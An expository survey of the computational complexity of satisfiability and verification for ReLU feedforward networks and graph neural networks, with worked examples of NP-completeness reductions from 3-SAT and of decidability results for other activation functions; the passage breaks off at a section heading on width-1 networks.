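# The Complexity of Satisfiability for ReLU Networks and Graph Neural Networks

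## The satisfiability question, the networks and the complexity classes

The satisfiability problem for neural networks is to decide, given a trained network and a specification, whether some allowed input yields an allowed output. The specification is a list of linear inequalities, some defining the allowed inputs and the rest defining the allowed outputs. Researchers who study feedforward networks also call this problem reachability.

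The satisfiability question is mainly used in formal verification, which tries to prove that a system behaves correctly on every possible input, whereas testing checks only some of them. For example, if a network sets the dose of an insulin pump, an engineer can specify the plausible sensor readings as the allowed inputs and doses above the safe maximum as the target outputs. The question is then whether any plausible reading leads to an overdose. If the answer is no, the network cannot overdose a patient whose readings are among the allowed inputs.

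The difficulty of the satisfiability question depends on the kind of network. For feedforward networks with the ReLU activation function, the question is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast algorithm that always works. For graph neural networks, which take a graph as input, it ranges from PSPACE-complete to undecidable, and even a small detail, such as whether each neuron's output has an upper limit, can change the difficulty.

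### Feedforward ReLU networks

A feedforward network is a sequence of layers. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. The layer maps its input x to f(Ax + b), which is the input to the next layer. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the activation function max(0, z), applied to each coordinate separately. The last layer usually omits it.

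Each neuron in a layer computes one coordinate of the layer's output. A ReLU neuron is active when it outputs its weighted sum and inactive when it outputs 0. An activation pattern assigns one of these two states to every ReLU neuron in the network. Under a fixed pattern, the network is a linear function of its input, so many arguments about these networks use activation patterns.

The layers between the input and output layers are hidden layers. A network's depth is the number of hidden layers, and its width is the number of neurons in the largest hidden layer. Papers count layers differently, so results on "two-layer" networks are easy to misread. A network with one hidden layer has depth 1, but Bollig counts two layers, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) counts three because it includes the input layer.

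The inputs may be any real numbers. The weights and biases have to be rational, because an algorithm needs a finite and exact description of the network. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of that description in bits. By Bollig's formula, the weight 1/1000 takes 14 bits and the weight 1/1,000,000 takes 24. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, defines the size of a network as the number of neurons times the bit length of the longest weight or bias, and adds the bits of the specification to get the size of the whole problem. A number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ takes only about a hundred bits to write, so an algorithm that counts up to it one step at a time takes time exponential in that length.

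Sälzer and Lange define a specification as a conjunction of linear inequalities with rational constants, such as 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 5, without disjunction or negation. An equation can be written as two inequalities. The satisfiability problem is to decide, given a network N, an input specification and an output specification, whether there is a real vector x such that x satisfies the input specification and N(x) satisfies the output specification.

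Bollig's lecture notes contain a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLU neurons in one hidden layer, and all biases equal to 0:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

For every number t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so the last two neurons together contribute x₂ to y. Therefore y = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂ = max(x₁, x₂). For example, on the input (3, −2), the hidden neurons output 5, 0 and 2, so y = 5 + 0 − 2 = 3.

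Now suppose the allowed inputs are all pairs (x₁, x₂) with x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. The output can be 3/4 or more, because on the input (3/4, 1/4) the hidden neurons output 1/2, 1/4 and 0, which add up to 3/4.

The output cannot be 1/4 or less. Checking a single point cannot prove this, because a proof has to cover every allowed input. Since x₂ is never negative, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = 0, so only the first neuron still has two possible states. If it is active, then x₁ ≥ x₂ and y = x₁. If it is inactive, then x₁ < x₂ and y = x₂. In both cases y is the larger input, so an output of at most 1/4 would force both inputs to be at most 1/4, and they could not add up to 1. Three neurons have at most eight activation patterns, and the specification left only two to check here, but a thousand neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

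### Robustness as a satisfiability question

A classifier has one output per class and assigns an input to the class with the largest output. It is robust at a given input if small changes to that input never change the class. Wurm writes this condition with linear inequalities. If the given input p has class j and each coordinate may change by at most ε, the allowed inputs x form a box defined by pᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ pᵢ + ε for each coordinate i. The network is robust on the box if output j is at least as large as every other output everywhere in the box.

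A violation is an x in the box that makes output k larger than output j for some rival class k. Whether one exists for a given k is a satisfiability question, so a classifier with m classes needs m − 1 of them. The network is robust exactly when every answer is no. "Larger" is a strict inequality, which the definition of a specification does not include. Counting a tie as a failure removes the problem. Wurm instead keeps the strict inequality and relies on the known result that systems mixing strict and non-strict linear inequalities remain easy to solve.

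Adding a second output that always equals 1 turns the maximum network into an example classifier. At the point (1/2, 1/2) the outputs are 1/2 and 1, so the predicted class is the second. With ε = 1/4, both inputs stay at or below 3/4, so the first output never reaches 1 and the classifier is robust. With ε = 3/4, the box contains (5/4, 1/2), where the first output is 5/4 and the predicted class changes to the first.

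The translation depends on how one measures a small change. Limiting the largest change in any coordinate gives a box, and limiting the sum of the absolute changes also gives linear constraints. Euclidean distance gives a round ball, which linear inequalities cannot describe exactly, and Wurm's upper bounds do not apply to it.

Properties that compare two inputs or two networks can also be posed as satisfiability questions, if one runs two networks side by side and treats them as one. For example, a lender might want to know whether two applicants who differ only in gender can get different decisions. The lender can take two copies of the network, require their inputs to agree on everything except gender, and look for different outputs. Checking whether a small network can replace a large one works the same way. Bollig gives a second network with the same shape as the maximum network but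 with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and remarks that it is less clear what this one computes. Its outputs on (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) are 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, all close to the maximum. Whether it ever misses the maximum by more than 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 100 is a satisfiability question, and the answer is yes, because on (100, 0) it gives about 107.9.

In all these cases, "the network is safe" is a claim about every allowed input, and satisfiability is the question of whether some allowed input breaks it. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) describes verification as the question of whether all inputs from a given set produce outputs in a given set. The answer is no if any output violates one of the inequalities that define the safe set. Verification and satisfiability are therefore complementary,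 meaning that a yes to one is a no to the other, apart from the small extra step of choosing which inequality to violate.

### Graph neural networks

The input of a graph neural network (GNN) is a finite graph whose nodes carry vectors of numbers. The graph may be a molecule with atoms as nodes, or a social network in which an edge from one person to another means "follows". *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2026) gives two reasons not to feed a table of the graph's edges to an ordinary network. Such a network would handle graphs of only one size, and its answer might change if the same nodes were listed in another order. A GNN avoids both problems by running the same small computation at every node.

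The computation proceeds in message-passing rounds, which are the GNN counterpart of depth. In each round every node v replaces its vector by

new(v) = α( C · old(v) + A · [sum of old(u) over the nodes u that v points to] + R · [sum of old(u) over all nodes u] + b )

Here C, A and R are matrices of rational weights, b is a bias vector and α is the activation function. They may differ between rounds, but all nodes share them within a round. The second term is the local sum aggregation and the third is the global readout. Many GNNs have no global readout, which is equivalent to setting R to zero.

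*Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) uses a slightly more general formula, with another matrix for the nodes that point to v. A GNN that uses both directions is bidirectional, and one that ignores incoming edges is outgoing-only. The inputs are coloured graphs, in which each node has some colours from a finite list. A node's starting vector has a 1 for each colour the node has and a 0 for each colour it lacks.

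The results on GNNs repeatedly use two activation functions, plain ReLU and truncated ReLU. Truncated ReLU, min(1, max(0, z)), equals ReLU for inputs up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. It keeps every value between 0 and 1, whereas under plain ReLU a node with a million neighbours can reach a value in the millions.

Schwarzentruber works through one round on a graph with nodes u, v and w, whose starting labels are 0, 1 and 1. The edges run from u to v, u to w, v to w and w to u. The rule multiplies a node's own label by −3, adds twice the sum of its neighbours' labels and applies ReLU. The last column gives the result for truncated ReLU.

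| Node | Own label | Points to | Neighbour sum | −3 · own + 2 · sum | ReLU | Truncated ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | v, w | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| v | 1 | w | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| w | 1 | u | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

A second round with the rule "own value plus neighbour sum" and plain ReLU gives 4, 0 and 4. Node w now has a value that came from u, and with more rounds information travels further along the edges. A global readout would include distant nodes in a single round. The labels sum to 2, so a readout with weight 1 on that sum would have made the first-round values 6, 1 and −1 before the activation function, and v would have ended at 1 instead of 0.

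In Benedikt and colleagues' definition, the GNN accepts a node if the first entry of the node's vector after the last round is at least 1/2, and rejects it otherwise. They note that another threshold would not affect the results. After the two rounds above, the GNN accepts u and w and rejects v.

GNN satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a given GNN accepts at least one graph with a marked node. The number of nodes, the edges and the colours can all vary, and the definition sets no limit on the size of the graph, whereas in the feedforward problem the number of inputs is fixed and only their values can vary.

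That freedom matters even for tiny networks. Consider a GNN with one round and one colour, red, that counts a node's red neighbours, subtracts 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 and applies truncated ReLU. It accepts a node only if the node has at least 2¹⁰⁰ red neighbours. The GNN is satisfiable and its bias takes only about a hundred bits to write down, but every graph with an accepted node has more than 10³⁰ nodes, too many for anyone to store.

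### Complexity classes and reductions

Complexity theory classifies decision problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input size. Linear programming, which includes deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution, is in P.

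NP contains the problems in which every yes-instance has a certificate of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Textbooks often describe this with a nondeterministic machine that guesses the certificate and then checks it. For feedforward satisfiability, the obvious certificate is the input x, which can be checked by running the network on it and comparing the result with the specification. This works only if every satisfiable instance has a suitable x with a short description, which must be proved.

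In coNP, it is the "no" answers that have short certificates. For example, whether a network is robust on a given box is a coNP question, because a single bad input shows that it is not. A proof of robustness has to cover the whole box, and no one knows a form of proof that is always short.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because the algorithm can reuse its memory, it can go through exponentially many candidates one after another. NEXPTIME is defined like NP, except that the certificate and the time for checking it may both be exponentially long. An exponentially large graph can therefore be a certificate for NEXPTIME, whereas the graph with 2¹⁰⁰ nodes is far too long to be one for NP.

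A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, even with unlimited time and memory. A program can, in principle, confirm that a GNN on coloured graphs is satisfiable by listing all finite coloured graphs in order of size, running the GNN on each and stopping when it accepts a node. If the GNN is unsatisfiable, the program runs forever, so this search never confirms that a GNN is unsatisfiable. Where GNN satisfiability is undecidable, no computable formula bounds the size of the smallest accepted graph, because otherwise a program could decide satisfiability by checking every graph up to that bound.

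Theorists compare problems using polynomial-time reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. Any fast algorithm for Y then gives one for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. For example, Wurm reduces robustness to verification in linear time by leaving the network unchanged and writing the box and the comparison between classes as specifications. A problem is hard for a complexity class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

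As Froese and colleagues note, a problem is coNP-complete exactly when its complement is NP-complete. Feedforward satisfiability is NP-complete, and Wurm shows that the corresponding safety problems, verification and robustness on a box, are both coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

P lies within both NP and coNP, those two lie within PSPACE, and PSPACE lies within NEXPTIME. It is mostly unknown which of these inclusions are strict. Researchers generally believe that P differs from NP and that NP differs from both coNP and PSPACE, but they have proved none of this, and they have not even ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. They have proved that NEXPTIME is strictly larger than NP, and hence larger than P, so a NEXPTIME-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Neither this lower bound nor undecidability depends on an unproved conjecture. The belief that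 NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems also have no polynomial-time algorithms is well supported but unproved.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a more exact conjecture about 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. It held that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it, and OpenAI checked the proof with the software Lean. 许 (2026) reported in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that the computer scientist Ryan Williams of MIT led the outside effort to understand and verify the result, together with the two researchers who had proposed the hypothesis. An algorithm can beat that bound and still be far from polynomial, and Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer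 science?* that the refutation does not make P equal to NP. NP-completeness means what it did before. However, researchers had derived more precise lower bounds on running time from the hypothesis, such as the one by Froese and colleagues for deciding whether a ReLU layer ever sends two inputs to the same output, and these no longer follow.

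## Why satisfiability of feedforward ReLU networks is NP-complete

Proving that a problem is NP-complete requires showing that it is in NP and that it is NP-hard. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves both for ReLU networks in an appendix. The paper is mainly about a verification program of the same name, which it uses to prove safety properties of networks in a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

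The theorem is correct, but each half of that proof has a gap, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and closed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. Both gaps arise because a network's inputs are real numbers, whereas a certificate must be a finite string and a logical variable has only two values.

### A certificate of bounded length

Katz and colleagues used the obvious certificate, the input x, but did not bound its size. An irrational input such as √2 has no finite binary expansion, and a rational one could have a numerator with exponentially many digits. If only such inputs satisfied some instance, x would be too long to write down in polynomial time.

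With a different activation function, every satisfying input can be exponentially longer than the instance. If neurons could square their inputs, a network with inputs x₀, x₁, …, x₄₀ could have outputs x₀² − x₁, x₁² − x₂, and so on up to x₃₉² − x₄₀. If the specification requires x₀ = 2 and every output to be 0, exactly one input satisfies it. The last coordinate of that input is 2 squared forty times, which is 2^(2⁴⁰), a number with about a trillion binary digits, even though the instance fits on a page. A proof of membership in NP therefore has to use a property of ReLU that squaring lacks.

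The property that Sälzer and Lange use is that ReLU is linear in each of its two states. They guess the activation pattern instead of the input. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU neuron, including the bias, and let y be the neuron's output. The guessed pattern replaces the equation y = ReLU(z) by linear conditions:

- if the neuron is active, z ≥ 0 and y = z;
- if the neuron is inactive, z ≤ 0 and y = 0.

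These conditions form a linear program together with the equations of the output layer and the inequalities of the specification. The variables are the network's inputs and the outputs of all its neurons, and the program's size is proportional to the size of the original instance.

The linear program has a solution for some pattern exactly when the original instance is satisfiable. If x is a satisfying input, running the network on x determines which neurons are active, and the computed values solve the linear program for that pattern. Conversely, any solution of the linear program includes values for the inputs, and the conditions force every neuron's variable to equal the value the network computes from them, so those inputs satisfy the instance. When z = 0, both options in the list apply, but the choice makes no difference because both give y = 0.

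The certificate is thus one bit per ReLU neuron, giving the neuron's state. Checking it means solving one linear program, which takes polynomial time. The real numbers do not have to be guessed, because the linear program finds them.

The argument also gives the bound that Katz and colleagues needed. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose length in bits is polynomial in the length of the program. One can always find such a solution by turning some of the inequalities into equations and solving the resulting system. Cramer's rule then expresses each coordinate as a quotient of two determinants. The determinant of a matrix with N rows is a sum of N! products, but N! has only about N log N bits, so a matrix with short entries has a short determinant.

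Every satisfiable instance therefore has a satisfying input with a short description, as Sälzer and Lange note in their longer article of 2022. This makes the original certificate valid, though the original proof did not explain why. According to the same article, Katz and colleagues published an extended version of their paper in 2021 that corrected the proof of NP-hardness but still gave no bound on the size of the satisfying input.

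Many verification programs use activation patterns in another form, mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron gets an extra variable s ≥ 0 and a switch d that is either 0 or 1, with the conditions

z = y − s,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ M(1 − d),  s ≤ M·d

for a large constant M. If d = 0, then s = 0 and y = z, so the neuron is active. If d = 1, then y = 0 and the neuron is inactive. The constant M has to be at least as large as any value that z or −z can take. Sälzer and Lange point out that such a bound is guaranteed to exist only if the specification limits every input, and for this reason they did not base their proof on this translation.

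The certificate also covers specifications that contain "or" and "not". For each "or", it records which side holds. A negated inequality becomes a strict inequality in the opposite direction, and linear programs with strict inequalities are still solvable in polynomial time. Bollig proves NP-completeness for a larger class of formulas, which can refer to several networks at once and so can express comparisons between two networks.

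*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) instead encodes the specification's logic in the network. If two conditions on the outputs are u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, the value −ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v) is 0 when both hold and negative otherwise, so a single output can test for both. To test for u < 0, the paper adds an input ε that must be positive and asks whether −ε − u ≥ 0. The number of added neurons is proportional to the length of the specification. Any logical combination of linear conditions on the outputs thus reduces to whether one output can be at least 0.

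### All patterns of a two-neuron network

The running example in *Reluplex* is a network with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output that always equals the input. The following weights give such a network:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the allowed inputs are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and we want to know whether y can be at least 1/2. Each of the four activation patterns gives a linear program small enough to solve by inspection.

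| h₁ | h₂ | Condition on x | Output y | Is y ≥ 1/2 possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, so x = 0 | x − (−x) = 2x = 0 | no |
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0 | x | yes, for 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 | 0 − (−x) = x | no |
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0, so x = 0 | 0 | no |

The certificate is the pattern "h₁ active, h₂ inactive", which takes two bits. Given this pattern, a verifier can confirm that the answer is yes by solving only the linear program in that row. If the question were whether y can be 2 or more, the answer would be no, and this method could prove it only by showing that all four programs, one for each pattern, are infeasible.

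The same enumeration works for any ReLU network. With k ReLU neurons there are 2ᵏ patterns, so an algorithm can solve 2ᵏ linear programs and answer yes if any of them has a solution. If k is bounded by a constant, this takes polynomial time, as Sälzer and Lange conclude in both of their articles. A network with ten ReLU neurons needs at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs it has and however long its weights are. A network with no ReLU neurons, in which every activation function is the identity, needs only one.

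For larger k, enumerating the patterns is infeasible. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLU neurons each, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns. To avoid checking most of them, their program extends the simplex method for linear programming. It lets some equations y = ReLU(z) fail temporarily, corrects them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when the corrections do not succeed. This helped a great deal on their networks, but in the worst case the program still has to split on every neuron. Because 3-SAT reduces to this problem, a method without such bad cases is unlikely to exist.

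### From 3-SAT to a network with one hidden layer

A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, and each clause joins three literals by "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause.

The natural way to encode such a formula is a network with one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The literal "x" then has the value x, and the literal "not x" has the value 1 − x. Let s be the sum of the three literals of a clause. As long as all inputs are 0 or 1, s counts the true literals. Katz and colleagues compute

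1 − ReLU(1 − s)

for each clause, which is 0 if no literal is true and 1 if at least one is. The sum of these values over all m clauses is the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies, so the specification can require the sum to be m.

Fractional inputs break this encoding. If every input is 1/2, then every literal is 1/2, every clause has s = 3/2, and the sum is m, so the requirement holds even for unsatisfiable formulas. The specification cannot exclude such inputs, because a linear inequality that holds at 0 and at 1 also holds at every point between them, so the network has to distinguish 0 and 1 from the fractions.

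Katz and colleagues tried to do this with the term ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε. They required its value to be at most ε and claimed that this holds only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. However, Sälzer and Lange show that for any ε up to 1/2, every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement. At x = 1/2, for example, the term is 0, so the input with every value set to 1/2 is still allowed, and the reduction turns every 3-SAT formula into a satisfiable instance. An independent 2018 proof by Ruan and colleagues has a related fault, because it treats the sign of a number as a truth value even though the signs of numbers do not determine the sign of their sum.

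The corrected term is

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2)

which equals the distance between x and 1/2. On the interval from 0 to 1 it never exceeds 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only at the two endpoints. Requiring the largest possible value therefore forces x to be 0 or 1.

In the 2022 article, Sälzer and Lange combine this term with the clauses in a single hidden layer. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, let sⱼ be the sum of the literals in clause j. The network computes

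N(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

where i runs over the variables and j over the clauses. The hidden layer has 2n + m neurons, and there is one output. The specification allows inputs with 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every i and asks for the output n/2.

The first sum is at most n/2, with equality only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative and is subtracted from the first, so the output is n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause subtracts anything. For inputs of 0 and 1, a clause subtracts 1 if all its literals are false and 0 otherwise. The inputs that give n/2 are therefore exactly the satisfying assignments of the formula. The network has only 2n + m hidden neurons with very short weights, so constructing it takes polynomial time, which completes the reduction.

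As an example, take the formula

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃)

with three variables and two clauses. The network has eight hidden neurons, and the target output is 3/2. The first clause has s₁ = x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) and subtracts ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂). The second has s₂ = (1 − x₁) + x₂ + x₃ and subtracts ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Sum of distances from 1/2 | Clause 1 subtracts | Clause 2 subtracts | Output |
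|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), satisfying | 3/2 | 0 | 0 | 3/2 |
| (1, 0, 0), falsifying | 3/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1/2, 1/2), fractional | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

On the falsifying input, x₁ is true and the other two variables are false, so every literal of the second clause is false and the clause subtracts 1. On the fractional input, x₂ and x₃ each contribute 1/2 to the second clause, for a total of 1, so the clause subtracts nothing. The output still misses the target because x₂ and x₃ add nothing to the sum of distances.

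The set of allowed inputs is a box centred at (1/2, …, 1/2), like the boxes in robustness questions. Adding a second output that always equals n/2 turns the construction into a robustness question. At the centre of the box, the first output is at most 0, so the network predicts the second class. The first output never exceeds n/2 in the box and equals n/2 only at satisfying assignments. If a tie counts as a failure, the classifier is robust on the box exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Robustness is therefore coNP-hard even for classifiers with one hidden layer and two classes.

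The problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so limiting depth does not make it easy. In the reduction, the number of inputs and the width of the hidden layer both grow with the size of the formula, so the reduction does not show whether the problem stays hard when either is limited.

### Restrictions that leave the problem hard

Sälzer and Lange call a specification simple if each of its inequalities contains only one variable, as in x₁ ≤ 1. Simple specifications can limit each input and each output separately but cannot relate two of them. The specification in this reduction is simple, so the problem is NP-hard even when only simple specifications are allowed.

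Another possible restriction concerns the individual neurons. In the network above, each clause neuron combines three inputs, and one might suspect that this mixing causes the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard if every ReLU neuron has at most one input with a nonzero weight, provided that the network may also contain neurons with the identity as activation function. Their construction moves the clauses into the output specification. For each clause, an identity neuron outputs the sum sⱼ, and the specification requires sⱼ ≥ 1. One further output adds up the terms

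ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2) − 1/2

over all variables, and the specification requires this total to be 0.

If each of these terms has its own output, this version needs no bounds on the inputs in Sälzer and Lange's specification. If the network outputs only their sum, a value above 1 in one coordinate can compensate for a value strictly between 0 and 1 in another, so the input specification should also require 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1. Every term is then at most 0, so a sum of 0 forces all of them to be 0. The clauses are now ordinary linear inequalities, so the problem is hard even though the 2n ReLU neurons only force n numbers to be 0 or 1.

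If identity neurons are not available, two nonzero inputs per neuron suffice. The clause can then be computed in steps, as

ReLU(1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − a − b) − c))

for literals a, b and c. If all three are 0, the innermost value is 1, the next is 1 and the result is 0. If at least one is 1, the result is 1. This uses more layers but never combines more than two values at a time. More generally, two ReLU neurons can replace any identity neuron, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. The replacement makes a layer wider but does not add a layer, so the hardness result for one hidden layer also holds when ReLU is the only activation function in that layer.

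The weights are a further possible source of difficulty. The reductions so far use particular values such as −1, 1/2 and 1, and a trained network is unlikely to contain exactly these. Sälzer and Lange therefore fix any two positive rational numbers c and d and allow only −c, 0 and d as weights and biases. The problem is still NP-hard with simple specifications. The two truth values are no longer 0 and 1 but the two numbers at which the expression

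d − c·ReLU(−c·x) − c·ReLU(d·x)

is 0, namely −d/c² and 1/c. With c = 2 and d = 3, for instance, these are −3/4 and 1/2. At both points the active ReLU neuron outputs 3/2, so the expression is 3 − 2 · 3/2 = 0. Chains of identity neurons build the other constants that the construction needs, by multiplying repeatedly by −c. The resulting networks have six hidden layers, whatever the formula.

Satisfiability remains NP-hard without the weight 0 if c = d and the specification may relate different inputs to each other, so the hardness is not limited to sparse networks. The networks above all use zero weights to exclude values from the previous layer, because each clause contains only three variables. Without zeros, every neuron receives every value from the previous layer, so the construction cancels the unwanted ones. It represents each variable by two inputs that the specification requires to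 be opposites, so giving both the weight c contributes c·x − c·x = 0. In later layers, it duplicates each neuron and cancels unwanted outputs by giving the two copies the weights c and −c.

These results make it unlikely that a simple restriction on depth, the form of the specification or the set of weights will give a class of networks that is both useful and easy to verify, as Sälzer and Lange also conclude. The results do not imply that a typical trained network is hard to verify, because each reduction produces networks designed to encode a formula. They are also consistent with the polynomial-time algorithm for a bounded number of ReLU neurons, since that number grows with the formula in every construction.

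### What changes with other activation functions

The 2022 article extends the proof of membership in NP to every piecewise linear activation function, that is, every function made of finitely many linear pieces. The certificate then records which piece applies at each neuron. Truncated ReLU, for example, has three pieces, for inputs below 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1. If the function jumps at the boundary between two pieces, the boundary point belongs to only one of them, so some conditions become strict inequalities, but these do not make the linear program harder to solve. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, also consist of piecewise linear operations when they use ReLU, so Sälzer and Lange conclude that their satisfiability problem is NP-complete too.

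Wurm uses the same idea to show that verification is in coNP for all piecewise linear activation functions. A certificate that a network violates a safety specification consists of the linear piece used at each neuron and the output inequality that fails. A certificate that two networks compute different functions consists of the pieces used in both networks and an output on which they differ.

With polynomial activation functions, the certificate no longer works. Fixing the pieces of z² does not help, because its only piece is not linear. Checking whether an input exists then means deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This problem is the existential theory of the reals, and its complexity class is ∃ℝ, which contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Researchers generally expect ∃ℝ to be larger than NP, but no one has proved this.

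Networks that can square can express every such system. Multiplication reduces to squaring through the identity

2ab = (a + b)² − a² − b²

and new variables can break any polynomial equation into steps of the form a + b = c and a · b = c. A network with one hidden layer can take all the variables as inputs and output (a + b)² − a² − b² − 2c for every product step, while the specification requires these outputs to be 0 and contains the addition steps directly. The term 2c also comes from squares, since 2c = (c + 1)² − c² − 1. Satisfiability for networks with the squaring activation is therefore complete for ∃ℝ, even with one hidden layer. The trillion-digit input in the earlier example shows what goes wrong with the simplest certificate, and an equation such as x² = 2 has no rational solution at all.

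*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of problems related to ∃ℝ, lists satisfiability of neural networks as ∃ℝ-hard for many common nonlinear activation functions, not just this one, and credits the result to a 2023 paper by Wurm. Problems in ∃ℝ are at least decidable, because Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides any statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, and the logical connectives and quantifiers.

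Engineers have long used two activation functions that involve exponentials, the sigmoid function σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) and the similar hyperbolic tangent, tanh. For networks with such functions, even checking a proposed input is a problem. A sigmoid network generally produces irrational numbers, and Wurm notes that it might be impossible to determine which of two outputs is larger. A ReLU network turns rational inputs into rational outputs, which a computer can compare exactly.

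In the 1950s Tarski asked whether his algorithm could be extended to statements that also contain the exponential function. Bollig's 2026 lecture notes still list this question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, as open. Isac and colleagues consider neural networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). They prove that satisfiability for these networks is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

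One direction of the proof translates the network into a statement about real numbers. The equation y = σ(x) becomes (eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ, and similar equations describe the other functions. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would then decide whether a suitable input exists.

The other direction has to recover multiplication and the exponential function from the four activation functions. The main step is to define the logarithm. For x ≥ 1 this is immediate, because NLReLU(x − 1) = ln x. For x between 0 and 1, Isac and colleagues use the identity

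σ⁻¹(x) − 2 · tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

in which σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. At x = 1/2, for example, the three terms on the left are 0, −ln 3 and ln(3/2), which add up to ln(1/2). A network has no neuron that computes an inverse, but a satisfiability question does not need one. The specification can require a sigmoid neuron to output x, and the neuron's input is then σ⁻¹(x).

Given the logarithm, we can define the exponential function as its inverse, and the product of two positive numbers a and b as the number whose logarithm is ln a + ln b. Negative numbers need only a case distinction by sign. The remaining difficulty is that satisfiability concerns only whether suitable numbers exist, whereas Tarski's problem also includes statements that alternate between "for all" and "there exists". Isac and colleagues resolve this with a theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie, which lets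 them consider only existence statements about a restricted version of the exponential function, e^(1/(1 + x²)).

The second direction of the equivalence depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, a positive answer to Tarski's question would still give an algorithm, but a negative answer would not show that none exists. Isac and colleagues also cite an earlier result that verification of sigmoidal networks with a single hidden layer is decidable. For ReLU networks, the problem remains NP-complete even with a single hidden layer. If the answer doesn't have to be exact and may be off by a small tolerance in the output, the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid networks as well.

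## Narrow networks and the effect of bounded width

The networks that encode 3-SAT formulas in the previous section are shallow but wide, because the reduction adds neurons for every variable and clause. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses becomes a network of width 6,000. The reduction therefore proves nothing about networks of width at most 4, for example, however deep they are.

A narrow, deep network resembles a program with very few variables. Each neuron in a layer stores one number, and each layer performs one step of the program. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ask how many numbers each layer must store before satisfiability becomes hard. Their networks have one output and one input x between 0 and 1, and a network is satisfiable if some x makes the output exactly 0. They prove that the problem is solvable in polynomial time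 at width 1 and NP-complete at width 4. At width 3, they prove NP-completeness only when x is restricted to a particular finite set of numbers, each encoding a truth assignment.

### Width 1 and the step to width 2

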